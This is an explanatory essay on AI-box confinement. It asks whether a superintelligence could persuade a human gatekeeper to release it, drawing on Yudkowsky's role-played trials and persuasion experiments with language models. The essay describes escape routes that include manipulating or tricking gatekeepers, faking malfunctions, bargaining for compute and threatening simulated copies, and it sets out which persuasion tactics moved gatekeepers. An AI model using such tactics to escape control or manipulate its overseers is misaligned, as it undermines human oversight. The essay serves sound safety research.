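# Persuasion by a superintelligence, and whether preparation can block it

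## The human gatekeeper and the two questions

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, including understanding people. For decades, writers on AI risk have discussed confining such a system as a precaution. It would run on a computer that has no network connection and controls no machinery, and it would exchange only text with a human operator. The operator would question the AI, read its answers and decide whether to release it. A gatekeeper is a person who can grant or refuse an AI something it is trying to get, typically release from confinement.

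Confinement guards against an AI that would break through software or hardware, but it is much less clear that it guards against one that persuades its human gatekeeper to let it out. Researchers study how a superintelligence might get a person to comply and which preparations would make the attempt fail. They draw on computer security, the psychology of influence, the philosophy of coercion, and decision theory (the formal study of rational choice).

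### From the machine to the person

Even a perfectly built isolated computer needs one opening. *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible* (2018), which examines whether humanity could safely read a message from another civilisation, imagines that the message contains an AI and that researchers hold it in isolation. The paper points out that the researchers have to converse with the AI, because otherwise running it would bring them no benefit. The same is true of an AI that people build themselves, since they switch it on to get answers, and those answers reach someone who can act on them.

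Whatever the AI achieves in the outside world therefore depends on that person's decisions. If an AI can escape through either a technical fault or the gatekeeper, its overall chance of escape is at least as large as its chance of escaping through the gatekeeper. Eliminating the technical risk does not reduce the human one. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016), a risk analysis, lists several ways an AI could escape containment. The AI could persuade or trick the gatekeepers, reach the outside by a method the designers failed to anticipate, or fake a malfunction so that the containment goes down for a while. Faking a malfunction can also depend on a person who believes the fault is real and switches something off.

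The AI could also ask for less than release. In the interstellar paper's example, it offers something of great value, such as a cure for cancer, in exchange for only a 10% increase in its computing capacity. A gatekeeper who would never release the AI might well agree to that.

### Yudkowsky's claim and the doubt it answered

The best-known form of the problem comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. In *AI-Box Experiments*, a mailing-list post of 6 July, Yudkowsky (2002) presents a conversation between two unnamed people. The first proposes keeping an AI in sealed hardware, with a single channel to its programmers, until they are sure it is safe. The second replies that this might hold an AI less intelligent than a human, but that a "transhuman" AI, one that thinks faster and better than people do, would just convince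 them to let it out. The first cannot see how it could do that by talking alone. The second answers that the AI would make its keeper want to release it, and that such a mind "can probably take over a human mind through a text-only terminal."

The first speaker is unmoved and says, "No matter what it says, I can always just say no." The speaker cannot imagine any words that would change the decision. The speaker also thinks refusal takes no skill, since a person can type "no" without winning the argument or even following it.

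A person's failure to imagine a winning appeal is weak evidence that none exists. If the AI understands people far better than they understand themselves, the person would fail to imagine the appeal either way. But this failure doesn't support Yudkowsky either, because it is no evidence that such an appeal exists. The point about refusal is harder to dismiss, since someone has to choose to type the command that releases the AI. Yudkowsky replies that this choice depends on what the person wants at that moment, and that the AI would be trying to change what the person wants. An earlier resolution to refuse keeps the AI in the box only if the gatekeeper still holds to it when making the choice.

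From the start, the dispute was partly about whether resolving in advance to resist would help. The second speaker invites the first to settle on any belief, "as strongly as you like, as far in advance as you like", and proposes a trial in which a human plays the AI. Yudkowsky had by then played the AI in two such trials, and he calls the results strictly anecdotal.

A day after the post, Yudkowsky told a sceptic on the same list that the claim was aimed at people who kept proposing to build an AI and hold it back until it convinced them that it was "Friendly", meaning safe in its goals. Under that plan, the AI is released once the gatekeeper believes it is safe. A safe AI can bring about that belief, but so can a dangerous one that is persuasive enough, and the gatekeeper has no sure way to tell from the conversation alone which kind it is.

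Yudkowsky's version of the scenario also gives one gatekeeper sole control over the decision, with the recognised right to make it and the physical means to carry it out. A real AI might escape by persuading a night janitor with a mobile phone if security were lax enough, but Yudkowsky set that case aside. This restriction makes the scenario a clean test of whether one determined person can resist persuasion, but an institution that really held such an AI could choose a different arrangement.

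### Persuasion, manipulation, offers, threats and compliance

Five terms recur throughout the subject, and in ordinary speech they run together.

| Term | Meaning | Gatekeeper example |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Changing what someone believes or does through communication | The AI presents evidence that its goals are safe, and the gatekeeper comes to trust it |
| Manipulation | Influence that works by exploiting weaknesses in judgement or emotion and not by giving good reasons | The AI plays on the gatekeeper's loneliness until refusal feels like betraying a friend |
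| Offer | A proposal to make someone better off if they comply | The AI promises a cure for a disease in return for release |
| Threat | A statement that one will impose a harm unless the other party complies | The AI says it will ruin the gatekeeper's reputation unless the gatekeeper releases it |
| Compliance | Doing what the AI asks, whether or not one has come to agree with it | The gatekeeper still thinks release is a mistake, and types the command |

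Definitions of persuasion vary in scope. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) defines AI persuasion as a process by which AI systems alter their users' beliefs. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, includes any influence aimed at belief or behaviour, and treats manipulation as the part that circumvents or degrades a person's capacity to reason. The broader definition suits the gatekeeper's case, where the damage comes from what the person does, but it must also cover threats. The study separates manipulation from coercion, which it describes as restricting a person's options by force, but a threat typed into a terminal is still communication that changes behaviour.

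An AI can persuade people without anyone intending it to. Burtell and Woodside describe the case of Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was asked in 2022 to check whether the company's chatbot LaMDA used discriminatory language. Lemoine came to believe that LaMDA was sentient, and went public after a supervisor dismissed the idea and placed him on leave. Google did not want LaMDA to convince anyone of this. One case is little evidence of how often this happens, but Lemoine had been assigned to inspect the system, and LaMDA was weak by 2026 standards.

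Manipulation is the hardest of the five to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups most accounts by whether they treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure, and finds clear cases that each fails to cover. For example, accounts that define manipulation as hidden influence have difficulty explaining nagging and guilt trips, which the target usually notices. Spotting a manipulative tactic may therefore not be enough for a gatekeeper to defeat it.

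*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) describes the theoretical distinction between manipulation and good reasons as important but hard to sustain in practice, because many interactions contain both. An AI might truthfully argue that more people will die with each month of delay, but phrase it to make the gatekeeper feel personally to blame. A gatekeeper who had resolved to weigh the good reasons and ignore the manipulation would have to separate them during the conversation, while the AI chose how to mix them.

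Whether a proposal is a threat or an offer depends on what it is compared with. Kiener's encyclopedia article *Coercion* describes a threat as a proposal to make someone worse off if they do not comply, and an offer as a proposal to make them better off. The philosopher Robert Nozick called the point of comparison the baseline, and distinguished what one would normally expect to happen from what morality requires. If an AI has supplied a hospital with drug designs every week and now says it will stop unless it gets a network connection, it is making a threat relative to what the hospital normally expects. If it had never supplied any designs and proposed to start in return for the connection, it would be making an offer. In both cases the gatekeeper chooses between having the designs and granting the connection, or doing neither. A gatekeeper who has vowed to refuse all threats but is open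 to offers needs to settle the baseline beforehand, or the AI can argue about which of the two it is making.

Some offers put as much pressure on a person as a threat. The interstellar paper imagines nightly conversations between the AI and a guard whose daughter is dying of cancer. A promised cure would leave the guard better off than expected, so it counts as an offer. But Kiener reports the philosopher Joel Feinberg's view that an offer coerces when it leaves a person no choice but to comply or suffer an unacceptable consequence, even if whoever makes the offer did not cause the predicament. The guard may feel unable to refuse the cure even though the AI did not cause the cancer.

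An AI in a sealed box has difficulty making threats because it can do little to anyone. It can threaten harm that it would carry out after escaping some other way, or harm inside its own computer, as in the threat to torture simulated copies of the gatekeeper with experiences indistinguishable from the original's.

### Complying without agreeing

A gatekeeper who says "I would never be convinced" is making a claim about their beliefs, but whether the AI stays in the box depends on what the gatekeeper does. A person can act on a request without believing that the action is right.

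Cialdini and Goldstein (2004), in *Social Influence*, a review of psychological research, define compliance as acquiescence to an explicit or implied request. This definition doesn't require agreement. A robbery victim, for example, can hand over a wallet without believing that the robber should have it. The review also discusses Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an experimenter told participants to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. Cialdini and Goldstein stress that the participants who obeyed opposed the orders in both feeling and attitude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a milder case from medical ethics, in which a doctor makes it clear that a patient's refusal to take a drug will be upsetting. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is the best option but takes it to keep the relationship pleasant.

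None of these people faced an AI, and the authority of an experimenter or a doctor in the same room may have no equivalent on a text terminal. But their behavior does show that a gap between belief and action exists in ordinary people under ordinary pressure. Experiments on AI persuasion can miss this gap if they measure only opinion. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. They asked participants to rate their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the exchange, then tested separately whether they would act on it, in one task with money.

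A gatekeeper can also lose every argument, conclude that the AI is probably safe, and still refuse to release it because the rule forbids it. Yudkowsky's protocol for the trials allows this, and even lets the gatekeeper refuse after declaring no interest in how the AI was built.

A gatekeeper might also be tricked into releasing the AI. In Cialdini and Goldstein's account, the target always recognises the request as a request. But a gatekeeper who accepts a blueprint for a useful machine, without knowing that the machine would free the AI, has agreed to take the blueprint and never considered release. Yudkowsky ruled that such a gift would not count as a win for the AI, even though it would free the AI outside a game, because the dispute was over whether a person would let it out voluntarily.

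### The two questions

Can a superintelligence find ways of inducing compliance that nobody foresaw? And can changes made beforehand render those ways ineffective?

No one can test the first question directly without a superintelligence, so the evidence has to come from weaker systems, human persuaders and theory. The answer matters because defences against known tactics, such as teaching gatekeepers to recognise a guilt trip, become less useful the more easily the AI can invent new tactics.

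Answering yes to the first question would still leave the second open. Preparation can mean training the person or adopting a refusal policy, which is a decision made in advance to reject a class of requests or threats whatever anyone says at the time. Both leave one person with the power to release the AI and rely on how that person behaves under pressure. The remaining option is to change the structure of the scenario: who can grant what, which messages can pass, and what each side stands to gain or lose. Someone without the power to release the AI could not let it out even if they believed everything it said.

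By late 2026, real AI use looked very different from one AI, one channel and one decision. ChatGPT alone has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news item that relays a Bloomberg report, and leading models also act through tools. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, describes OpenAI's Dots as assistants that browse the web, send email and make purchases through whatever accounts the user opens to them. Some of these actions require human approval. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a Dot that detects a price cut on a television its user has just bought and starts a refund request "once you approve", and Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, reports on a wallet feature that completes purchases with the user's approval. In this setting, the gatekeeper is whoever approves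 access, deployment or continued operation. That includes the administrator who gives an agent a password, the manager who signs off the deployment of a new model, anyone who decides whether a model already in service keeps running and, on a small scale, the user who taps "approve". These models are not superintelligences, and most of their requests are for permission to do what the user wanted done. The simplest defence in the 2002 story, planning to give the same answer to every request, is therefore no longer available, because a person who approves useful requests all day has to notice the one that calls for a refusal.

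## What role-played gatekeeper trials show

In Yudkowsky's AI-box experiment, a person plays the confined AI. Amateurs have played the game on and off since 2002, and their results have been influential because nobody can run the test with a real superintelligence. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), a paper on secure test environments for advanced AI, cites Yudkowsky's wins and concludes from them that past some level of intelligence, an untrusted AI should not hold two-way conversations with people.

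### How the game works

The two players meet in a private text chat. One plays the AI, and the other plays a gatekeeper who knows the project well and has sole authority to let the AI out. The gatekeeper must stay and talk until an agreed minimum time, usually two hours, has passed. The AI player cannot lose before then, and can still win afterwards if the gatekeeper chooses to keep talking. If the gatekeeper never releases the AI, the AI player pays a small sum agreed beforehand.

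Yudkowsky forbids the AI player from using real-world incentives. The AI may promise the gatekeeper anything within the game, but the person playing it may not offer real money or threaten violence. The AI player may lie and manipulate freely in the chat. However, the gatekeeper must release the AI knowingly and voluntarily, so tricking them into typing the winning phrase in answer to another question doesn't count.

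The AI player also decides many of the facts. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can answer "here it is", and both carry on as though the cure were real. If the gatekeeper inspects the AI's code, the AI player reports the results. If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the AI player can say that a week has passed. In exchange, the gatekeeper may resist by any means, including bad logic, flat refusal and dropping out of character, and makes the final decision on what the rules mean. Afterwards, neither player reveals anything but the outcome unless both consent.

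Yudkowsky wrote this protocol after his first two games. Before those games, the players had agreed only on secrecy and the two-hour minimum, though he says he followed the AI player's restrictions anyway.

### The record

In March 2002 Nathan Russell let Yudkowsky out and gave up $10. In July David McFadzean did the same and gave up $20. Other people then offered to pay thousands of dollars if Yudkowsky could get them to release him. He played three of these games, winning the first and losing the next two. He then stopped because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose.

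Justin Corwin ran by far the largest series, with 26 trials. LessWrong's *AI Boxing (Containment)*, a reference page on a web forum where many later players found each other, reports that Corwin approached the subjects himself, set no time limit, and won release in many trials but not all. Because he recruited people who had not sought out the game, his series avoids one concern about the other trials. But we can't calculate a success rate from "many".

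Several people have since written about their own games. In *Reflections on being an AI in a box*, Ron Garret (2008) describes failing to win release in two hours. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, the pseudonymous Tuxedage (2013) recounts losing a game as the AI in early 2013, then beating a gatekeeper called SoundLogic. Tuxedage won the other game in that title as the gatekeeper. In *AI Box Experiment Update #3*, Tuxedage reports that two gatekeepers, one called Alexei and one who stayed anonymous, refused to release the AI.

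pinkgothic (2015), in *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)*, describes a win and publishes most of the log. Double (2022), in *Gatekeeper Victory*, reports a failed attempt. Datawitch (2024), in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, gives a full account from the losing side, after a game against a housemate called Ra.

| AI player | Outcome | Stakes and conditions |
|---|---|---|
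| Yudkowsky, 2002 | 2 games, 2 releases | AI player pays $10 or $20 if the gatekeeper refuses; two-hour minimum |
| Yudkowsky, later games | 3 games, 1 release | Gatekeepers offered thousands of dollars, payable on release |
| Corwin | 26 trials, "many" releases | No time limit; Corwin approached the subjects |
| Garret, 2008 | 1 game, no release | Two hours |
| Tuxedage, 2013 | 4 games, 1 release | In the last two games, $300 to play and $750 if the AI player won; no release in either |
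| pinkgothic, 2015 | 1 game, 1 release | No stakes; release after 2 hours 32 minutes |
| Double, 2022 | 1 game, no release | Double played for the challenge |
| Ra, in Datawitch's report, 2024 | 1 game, 1 release | No money; about four hours; players lived together |

Leaving out Corwin's series, the table contains 13 games and six releases. These figures don't give a reliable success rate, because people are more likely to report a surprising result. One commenter on Datawitch's report had won as a gatekeeper but never written it up because the outcome seemed predictable. If 47 other refusals went unreported, the true rate would be one in ten. People have also overestimated how many AI players have won. Alexei challenged Tuxedage out of surprise that so many were winning, and learned afterwards that only three people ever had.

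Higher stakes may have helped gatekeepers hold out. Yudkowsky won both of his low-stakes games and one of three high-stakes ones, but this could easily be luck. If stakes made no difference, three wins spread at random over five games would include both low-stakes games 30% of the time. The gatekeeper who released him in a high-stakes game later gave better evidence, saying that they had set out to ignore the money because they were interested in Yudkowsky's methods, and that they doubted Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a real outside motive to win.

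Games in which a language model plays the boxed AI are hard to find, even from 2025 and 2026. In an informal recreation in October 2025, a person played the superintelligence instead, and Anthropic's model Claude played the investigator. The closest recent tests with a model as the persuader are the four experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), which covered ordinary persuasion by text and had no gatekeeper.

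### What moved the gatekeepers

pinkgothic wrote the most detailed account of a release. The gatekeeper, Tarwedge, gave pinkgothic a 0% chance of winning and said he would keep the AI in "by any means". He spent most of the session asking questions to run down the clock. pinkgothic played a well-meaning AI and argued that it was cruel to confine a mind that could suffer. Late in the game, the AI also became distressed about what its operators might already have done to it that it couldn't remember. As pinkgothic understood him afterwards, Tarwedge felt he had run out of arguments for keeping it in.

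The players had agreed that the AI would lose if it was still contained after two and a half hours. Tarwedge hadn't checked the clock and released it two minutes after that deadline, when he could have stopped talking and won. A colleague who reviewed the log as a neutral party accepted the AI's win but objected to the backstory, which put Tarwedge in charge of a project with competent engineers and may have made him readier to trust the AI they had built. pinkgothic expects the same appeal to fail with people who judge actions purely by their consequences.

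Tuxedage's wins and near-wins relied more on emotion than on argument. Tuxedage keeps the details private but describes the general approach as preparing a script, drawing the gatekeeper into the fiction until it feels real, and looking for whatever moves that particular person. After some thought, SoundLogic no longer stood by the decision and described it as a temporary phase that Tuxedage had induced. In a real case, such a change of mind would not help if the release could not be undone.

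Garret also treated the game as drama. He gave the AI a name, a personality and a long backstory, but lost. After talking to Yudkowsky some years later, he came to believe that Yudkowsky had won with a straightforward argument that release would do good. That is a guess, as Yudkowsky has said only that he used no clever trick and "did it the hard way".

Commenters have suggested two further kinds of appeal, though none of these accounts of a win confirms either. In the first, the AI player argues that somebody careless will soon build a worse AI and leave it unconfined, so the gatekeeper should release this one first. In the second, the AI player argues that losing the game would show the public that confinement is unsafe, so a gatekeeper who worries about AI has a reason to lose. pinkgothic mentions that some sceptics explain Yudkowsky's wins this second way. If they are right, those wins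 are worthless as evidence, since a real gatekeeper could not warn the world about a dangerous AI by setting it free. The ban on real-world incentives arguably excludes this argument, but outsiders cannot check whether Yudkowsky or his gatekeepers raised it.

### The dispute over secrecy

Yudkowsky keeps the transcripts secret because he expects that people who read one would say they wouldn't have fallen for it. The worry is reasonable, because an AI player picks tactics to suit one gatekeeper, and a reader who would have resisted those tactics might have given in to others.

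The reaction to pinkgothic's log partly bears him out. One commenter wrote that, if worried about the AI's intentions, "I would never do what the Gatekeeper did here", but still found the log very convincing evidence of what would happen with a real boxed AI. pinkgothic had assumed that Yudkowsky would oppose publication, but he said by email that he did not.

Other players have their own reasons for keeping quiet. Garret, an amateur magician, compares the game to a trick that stops working once the audience knows the method. Datawitch said things during the game that were too personal to post, and thinks the conversation would have gone differently without privacy. This is an obstacle to public trials, because a gatekeeper who expected an audience would guard against embarrassment as well as the AI.

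But secrecy also keeps people from learning how to resist. A commenter on Garret's post objected that magicians want their tricks to work, whereas here the goal is for the AI to fail, so people should publish the tactics and look for counters. Tuxedage's last reported game somewhat supports this. The anonymous gatekeeper had read Tuxedage's earlier write-ups, recognised the decisive move just in time, and credited the write-ups. However, a poster called Arenamontanus argued in Byzantine Laser's discussion thread *The AI Box Experiment* that published tactics would be ones humans can think of, and that building defences from them would be like chimpanzees designing a trap for humans that chimpanzees could not escape.

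Another poster in the same thread asked why anyone should believe that the games took place. Arenamontanus knew some of the players and vouched for their sincerity, but wanted a properly run trial that academics could cite as more than an anecdote. As a compromise, a commenter on Datawitch's report suggested letting a trusted reader see the log and answer a few questions, such as whether the AI player bribed the gatekeeper or whether the gatekeeper gave in to publicise AI risk. Tuxedage has used outside readers for two games, one won and one lost, and they confirmed that the players followed the rules. Such checks make outright fraud unlikely, but they don't establish how hard the gatekeeper was trying.

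### "Just say no"

Under Yudkowsky's rules, a gatekeeper can type "no" every few minutes for two hours and win. Tuxedage thought this went against the spirit of the game, and so wrote rules that ban one-letter replies and doing other things during the session. Even under these rules, Tuxedage expects gatekeepers to win by default and advises them to commit in advance to refusing.

Datawitch had a plan of this kind, which was to concede that the AI was right, if necessary, and stubbornly refuse anyway. The game lasted about four hours, and Datawitch could have declared victory at any moment in the second half, but stayed and typed the release phrase. Tuxedage's anonymous opponent planned to take nothing seriously, which worked until Tuxedage found a way to make the conversation matter to them personally. That gatekeeper held out, but reported coming close to giving in. Both plans ran into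 the problem Yudkowsky had raised in 2002, that the AI tries to change what the gatekeeper wants.

Sceptics reply that the gatekeepers in these games had little reason to hold firm. One commenter on Datawitch's report said they might let the AI out just because losing $25 would be less unpleasant than nearly two more hours of conversation. This is a serious flaw in the game as a model of reality, because a real gatekeeper could normally end the conversation. Yudkowsky later proposed a harder version that avoids this problem by letting the gatekeeper win instantly if they type that the AI is destroyed.

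Another commenter on the report offered to be the gatekeeper at odds of ten to one, staking at least $10,000 against $1,000, and predicted that nobody would accept. An AI player would break even by winning one game in eleven, or about 9%. Nobody in the discussion took the bet. This is some evidence that AI players doubt they could beat a gatekeeper with real money at risk, although few people want to play the AI however much they could win. Tuxedage found inventing manipulative tactics disturbing, and pinkgothic was physically shaking by the end.

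### From a human player to a superintelligence

The chance of release rises with the persuader's ability and falls with how much the gatekeeper stands to lose by giving in. The usual inference from these games, that a superintelligence could certainly talk its way out if a person can, ignores the second factor. Human persuaders sometimes succeeded when the gatekeeper had little to lose, and a superintelligence should do at least as well under the same conditions. But a real gatekeeper might believe that release would kill everyone, and the games can't show whether greater ability would overcome a so much stronger reason to refuse. In the five games in the table where the gatekeeper stood to lose hundreds of dollars or more, one gave in.

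Datawitch answers that the AI player in a game also has severe handicaps. Ra was not superintelligent, had only a few hours, and could win only if Datawitch agreed to it. A real AI might talk to its gatekeeper for eight hours a day, know far more about them, and look for technical ways out at the same time. It could also deliver a real cure for a disease, while a human player can only pretend to. Datawitch therefore regards human wins as at least weak evidence that a superintelligence could succeed. That seems right, but the game helps the AI player too. The gatekeeper has to keep listening, cannot consult a friend, and must let the AI player decide the result of every test. Prisoners have none of these advantages and rarely talk their way out, though prisons also avoid giving one guard sole power to release them.

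Blake Lemoine changed his mind about LaMDA through what Burtell and Woodside describe as extended one-on-one conversations, without a game or an invented backstory. He had no power to release anything, so his case shows a change of belief under real stakes but doesn't show what he would have done as a gatekeeper.

The games do refute a stronger claim, that nobody who had resolved to refuse would ever let an AI out after a text conversation, because one sincere release is enough to disprove it, however many refusals went unreported. They don't show that most people would give in, or that an institution could not find someone who would hold out. But choosing that person by their confidence would be a mistake. Tarwedge gave the human playing the AI a 0% chance of winning, the anonymous gatekeeper less than 1% and Alexei 2%, while Datawitch thought losing impossible. Two of the four released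 the AI, and the other two said they had come close. If the true chance had been 2%, it would take about a hundred such games to produce two releases, and so few people are willing to play the AI that nearly that many unreported games are unlikely.

Most of these gatekeepers already believed a real superintelligence might beat them. Alexei put the chance at 99% before playing. Yudkowsky had meant the test for people who thought even a superintelligence could not persuade them, but few of the later games involved such people. A better trial would recruit them from outside the AI-risk community, pay them well for refusing, and register every game in advance so that refusals counted too. It would also need a broader measure of success. In one informal game, the gatekeeper won under Yudkowsky's rules by stalling like a bureaucrat and never releasing the AI, but still granted it the medical databases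 of 500 hospitals, live video from people's phones and permission to release nanobots into the atmosphere.

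## Persuasion by information and argument

Role-played games can't show how an AI compares with a skilled human persuader, because people almost always play the AI. Controlled experiments in which language models argue about politics with thousands of paid participants provide some of this evidence. The participants aren't deciding whether to release anything dangerous, but the models rely mainly on facts and reasons, so the experiments measure the most ordinary way an AI could win over a gatekeeper.

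### AI against expert persuaders

The four text-persuasion experiments mentioned earlier are the most thorough comparison of AI with expert humans. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Most of the team work at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then exchanged messages, typically for about 14 minutes, with a human or an AI that argued for the proposal, and rated their agreement again. The researchers didn't tell them which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. A persuader's effect is the shift in agreement beyond the control group's, in percentage points (pp), where 1 pp is one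 point on the scale.

To find strong human opponents for the AI, the researchers ran a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants and invited roughly the top tenth to face it. They also recruited 56 debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

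| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect over control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 pp | 4.1 pp |

Even the best individual layperson or debater had an estimated effect of 9.9 pp, 4 pp below the AI's average.

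Coaching didn't close the gap either. For eight hours, 43 of the debaters used a tool that let them talk to the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. It also showed them how far each of their past conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54% more factual claims, but their effect rose by only 1 pp, which could be chance. The table slightly understates how much the coached debaters' deficit shrank, because the AI's lead before coaching was 6.0 pp in a separate analysis that estimates its effect study by study.

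### The number of claims

The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers made the AI write replies of about the debaters' length and wait about as long before sending them, its 4.1 percentage-point lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points.

The restriction removed the AI's advantage over humans, but the AI still moved people by nearly 10 percentage points, about as much as a world-class debater who had trained against it. An institution that limited a boxed AI to short, slow messages would still be dealing with a very good persuader.

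Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the advantage to the number of checkable factual claims, which the restriction cut from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for this number, the researchers found no significant difference between AI and humans.

The claims did not need to be true to persuade people. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims. Participants were also very poor at noticing errors. Their sense that a partner had lied or made things up barely correlated with how many of the partner's claims were false.

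The restriction changed length, speed and claim count together, so it can't establish that the number of claims alone caused the effect. Long, fast replies may also have given people less opportunity to think of objections. Even if the claims are responsible, it is unclear why. The researchers offer three possible reasons: each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person, or people may treat a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case.

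A gatekeeper's defense depends on which of these is right. If sheer quantity impresses people, a gatekeeper could learn to discount it. If a long list works because one item happens to suit the reader, a superintelligence that could predict that item would need only a few sentences, so limiting message length would be much less useful against it than against the models in the experiment.

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found the same link in an earlier and larger set of experiments, which tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. Each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 pp of persuasion on average. Telling models to focus on facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.3 pp under a basic instruction to 10.6 pp, but often made their claims less accurate. For one version of OpenAI's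 GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. Telling a model to fabricate information did not make it more persuasive, so the falsehoods look more like a side effect of making many claims than the reason those claims persuade.

Results from the United States complicate this account. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models with 19,145 people on the minimum wage and on college tuition for illegal immigrants. They borrowed the instruction to use facts and evidence, and it made OpenAI's models less persuasive. GPT-5's effect on the share of people who took the AI's side fell from 20 to 11 percentage points. Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok were slightly more persuasive with the instruction, but the difference was within the margin of error. Conversations with more sources and figures were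 also no more persuasive than others. Conversations in which the AI urged a specific action were much more persuasive, but this may be because an AI suggests actions such as phoning a politician only when the person already seems to agree.

The number of claims predicted persuasion well in the British experiments, but telling a model to use more facts doesn't always make it more persuasive. Chen and colleagues did find that every model beat a human campaign advertisement. On tuition, for example, the models moved 20 people in 100 and the advertisement moved 13 or 14. Part of that difference may be because the advertisement was a video of a minute or less, while the conversations with the models lasted about seven turns.

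Truth may still matter to persuasion on some topics. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), models argued for or against conspiracy theories with people who were unsure about them. Models allowed to lie could raise belief substantially as well as lower it. Telling them to give only accurate information made them much less able to raise it. One likely reason accuracy matters more here than on policy questions is that policy questions have true facts on both sides, while few true facts support a false theory.

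Like someone promoting a false theory, a dangerous AI that claims to be safe would be less convincing to its gatekeeper if it could say only true things. But instructing an AI to say only true things works only if it obeys, and people confine an AI because they aren't sure it will.

### Where a more persuasive AI could come from

The 2025 experiments also compared ways of making a model more persuasive. Post-training, further training that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from a large body of text, produced the largest gains, raising persuasiveness by up to 51%. Changing the model's instructions raised it by up to 27%.

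One post-training method used a second model to predict how much each possible reply would change the person's mind. The persuader wrote at least 12 replies at every turn, and the system sent the one predicted to have the largest effect. This raised the persuasive effect of open models, which anyone can download and modify, from 7.3 to about 9.6 percentage points. It also made a small open model as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o that was probably trained with about 50 times as much computing power.

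Making models larger helped less. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that ten times more training computation adds about 1.6 percentage points to a leading model's effect of 10.6 points. If that trend continued linearly, a model would need about 25 further tenfold increases to move people by 50 points. Size alone is therefore an implausible route to superpersuasion, meaning persuasive ability well beyond that of any human. The trend is weaker evidence about a superintelligence, which might differ from present models in much more than size. Two versions of GPT-4o of the same size already differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had post-trained them differently.

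Reading speed would also limit how much information an AI could give people. In the contest with experts, an AI that sent six replies in 14 minutes would have written about 1,800 words, or 126 a minute. Adults typically read around 240 words a minute, and participants needed some of the 14 minutes to type. A faster AI might double the amount before its reader fell behind. To be much more persuasive in one sitting, it would have to choose its words better.

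One obvious way to make arguments more persuasive is to tailor them to the person, and the worry about superintelligence depends heavily on this. So far the gains are tiny. Giving models personal information increased persuasion by 0.43 percentage points on average in the 2025 experiments, and Argyle et al. (2025) found that tailored messages had little advantage over sending everyone the same one.

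But these models had at most the person's initial rating, a short explanation of it, and nine facts such as age and political party. An AI that had worked with its gatekeeper for a year would have far more information. The experiments show that such a limited profile is of little use to present models, but they don't test what a superintelligence could do with a detailed one.

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that combining the most persuasive model, instructions, personal information and post-training would move people towards the AI's position by 15.9 percentage points on average, and by 26.1 points among those who initially disagreed. People who disagree have more room to move, which probably explains much of the difference. Still, a gatekeeper shouldn't treat their own initial opposition as evidence that argument won't move them.

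### How quickly the effect fades

Five to ten months after the contest with experts, 2,782 of the participants rated the proposals a third time. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 pp to 0.4 pp, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month.

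An AI that needs only one release command can succeed even if its persuasive effect fades soon afterwards, as it did with Tuxedage's opponent SoundLogic. Fading would protect the gatekeeper only if they had to wait before deciding and the AI couldn't renew the effect by talking to them in the meantime. Nobody has yet tested whether repeated open conversations only maintain a change of opinion or strengthen it.

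### From opinions to actions

All of these results concern what people say they believe. Hackenburg and colleagues tested behaviour in their fourth experiment by giving participants a £1 bonus and letting them donate any part of it to Save the Children. They chose this charity because the canvassers' firm had raised over £800,000 for it. Canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence in the pound compared with the control group, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased them by 21.3 pence.

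The AI therefore did more than three times as well as the professional canvassers at getting people to act, though the action cost people little. When the researchers gave the participants another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers any longer had a detectable effect on how much they donated.
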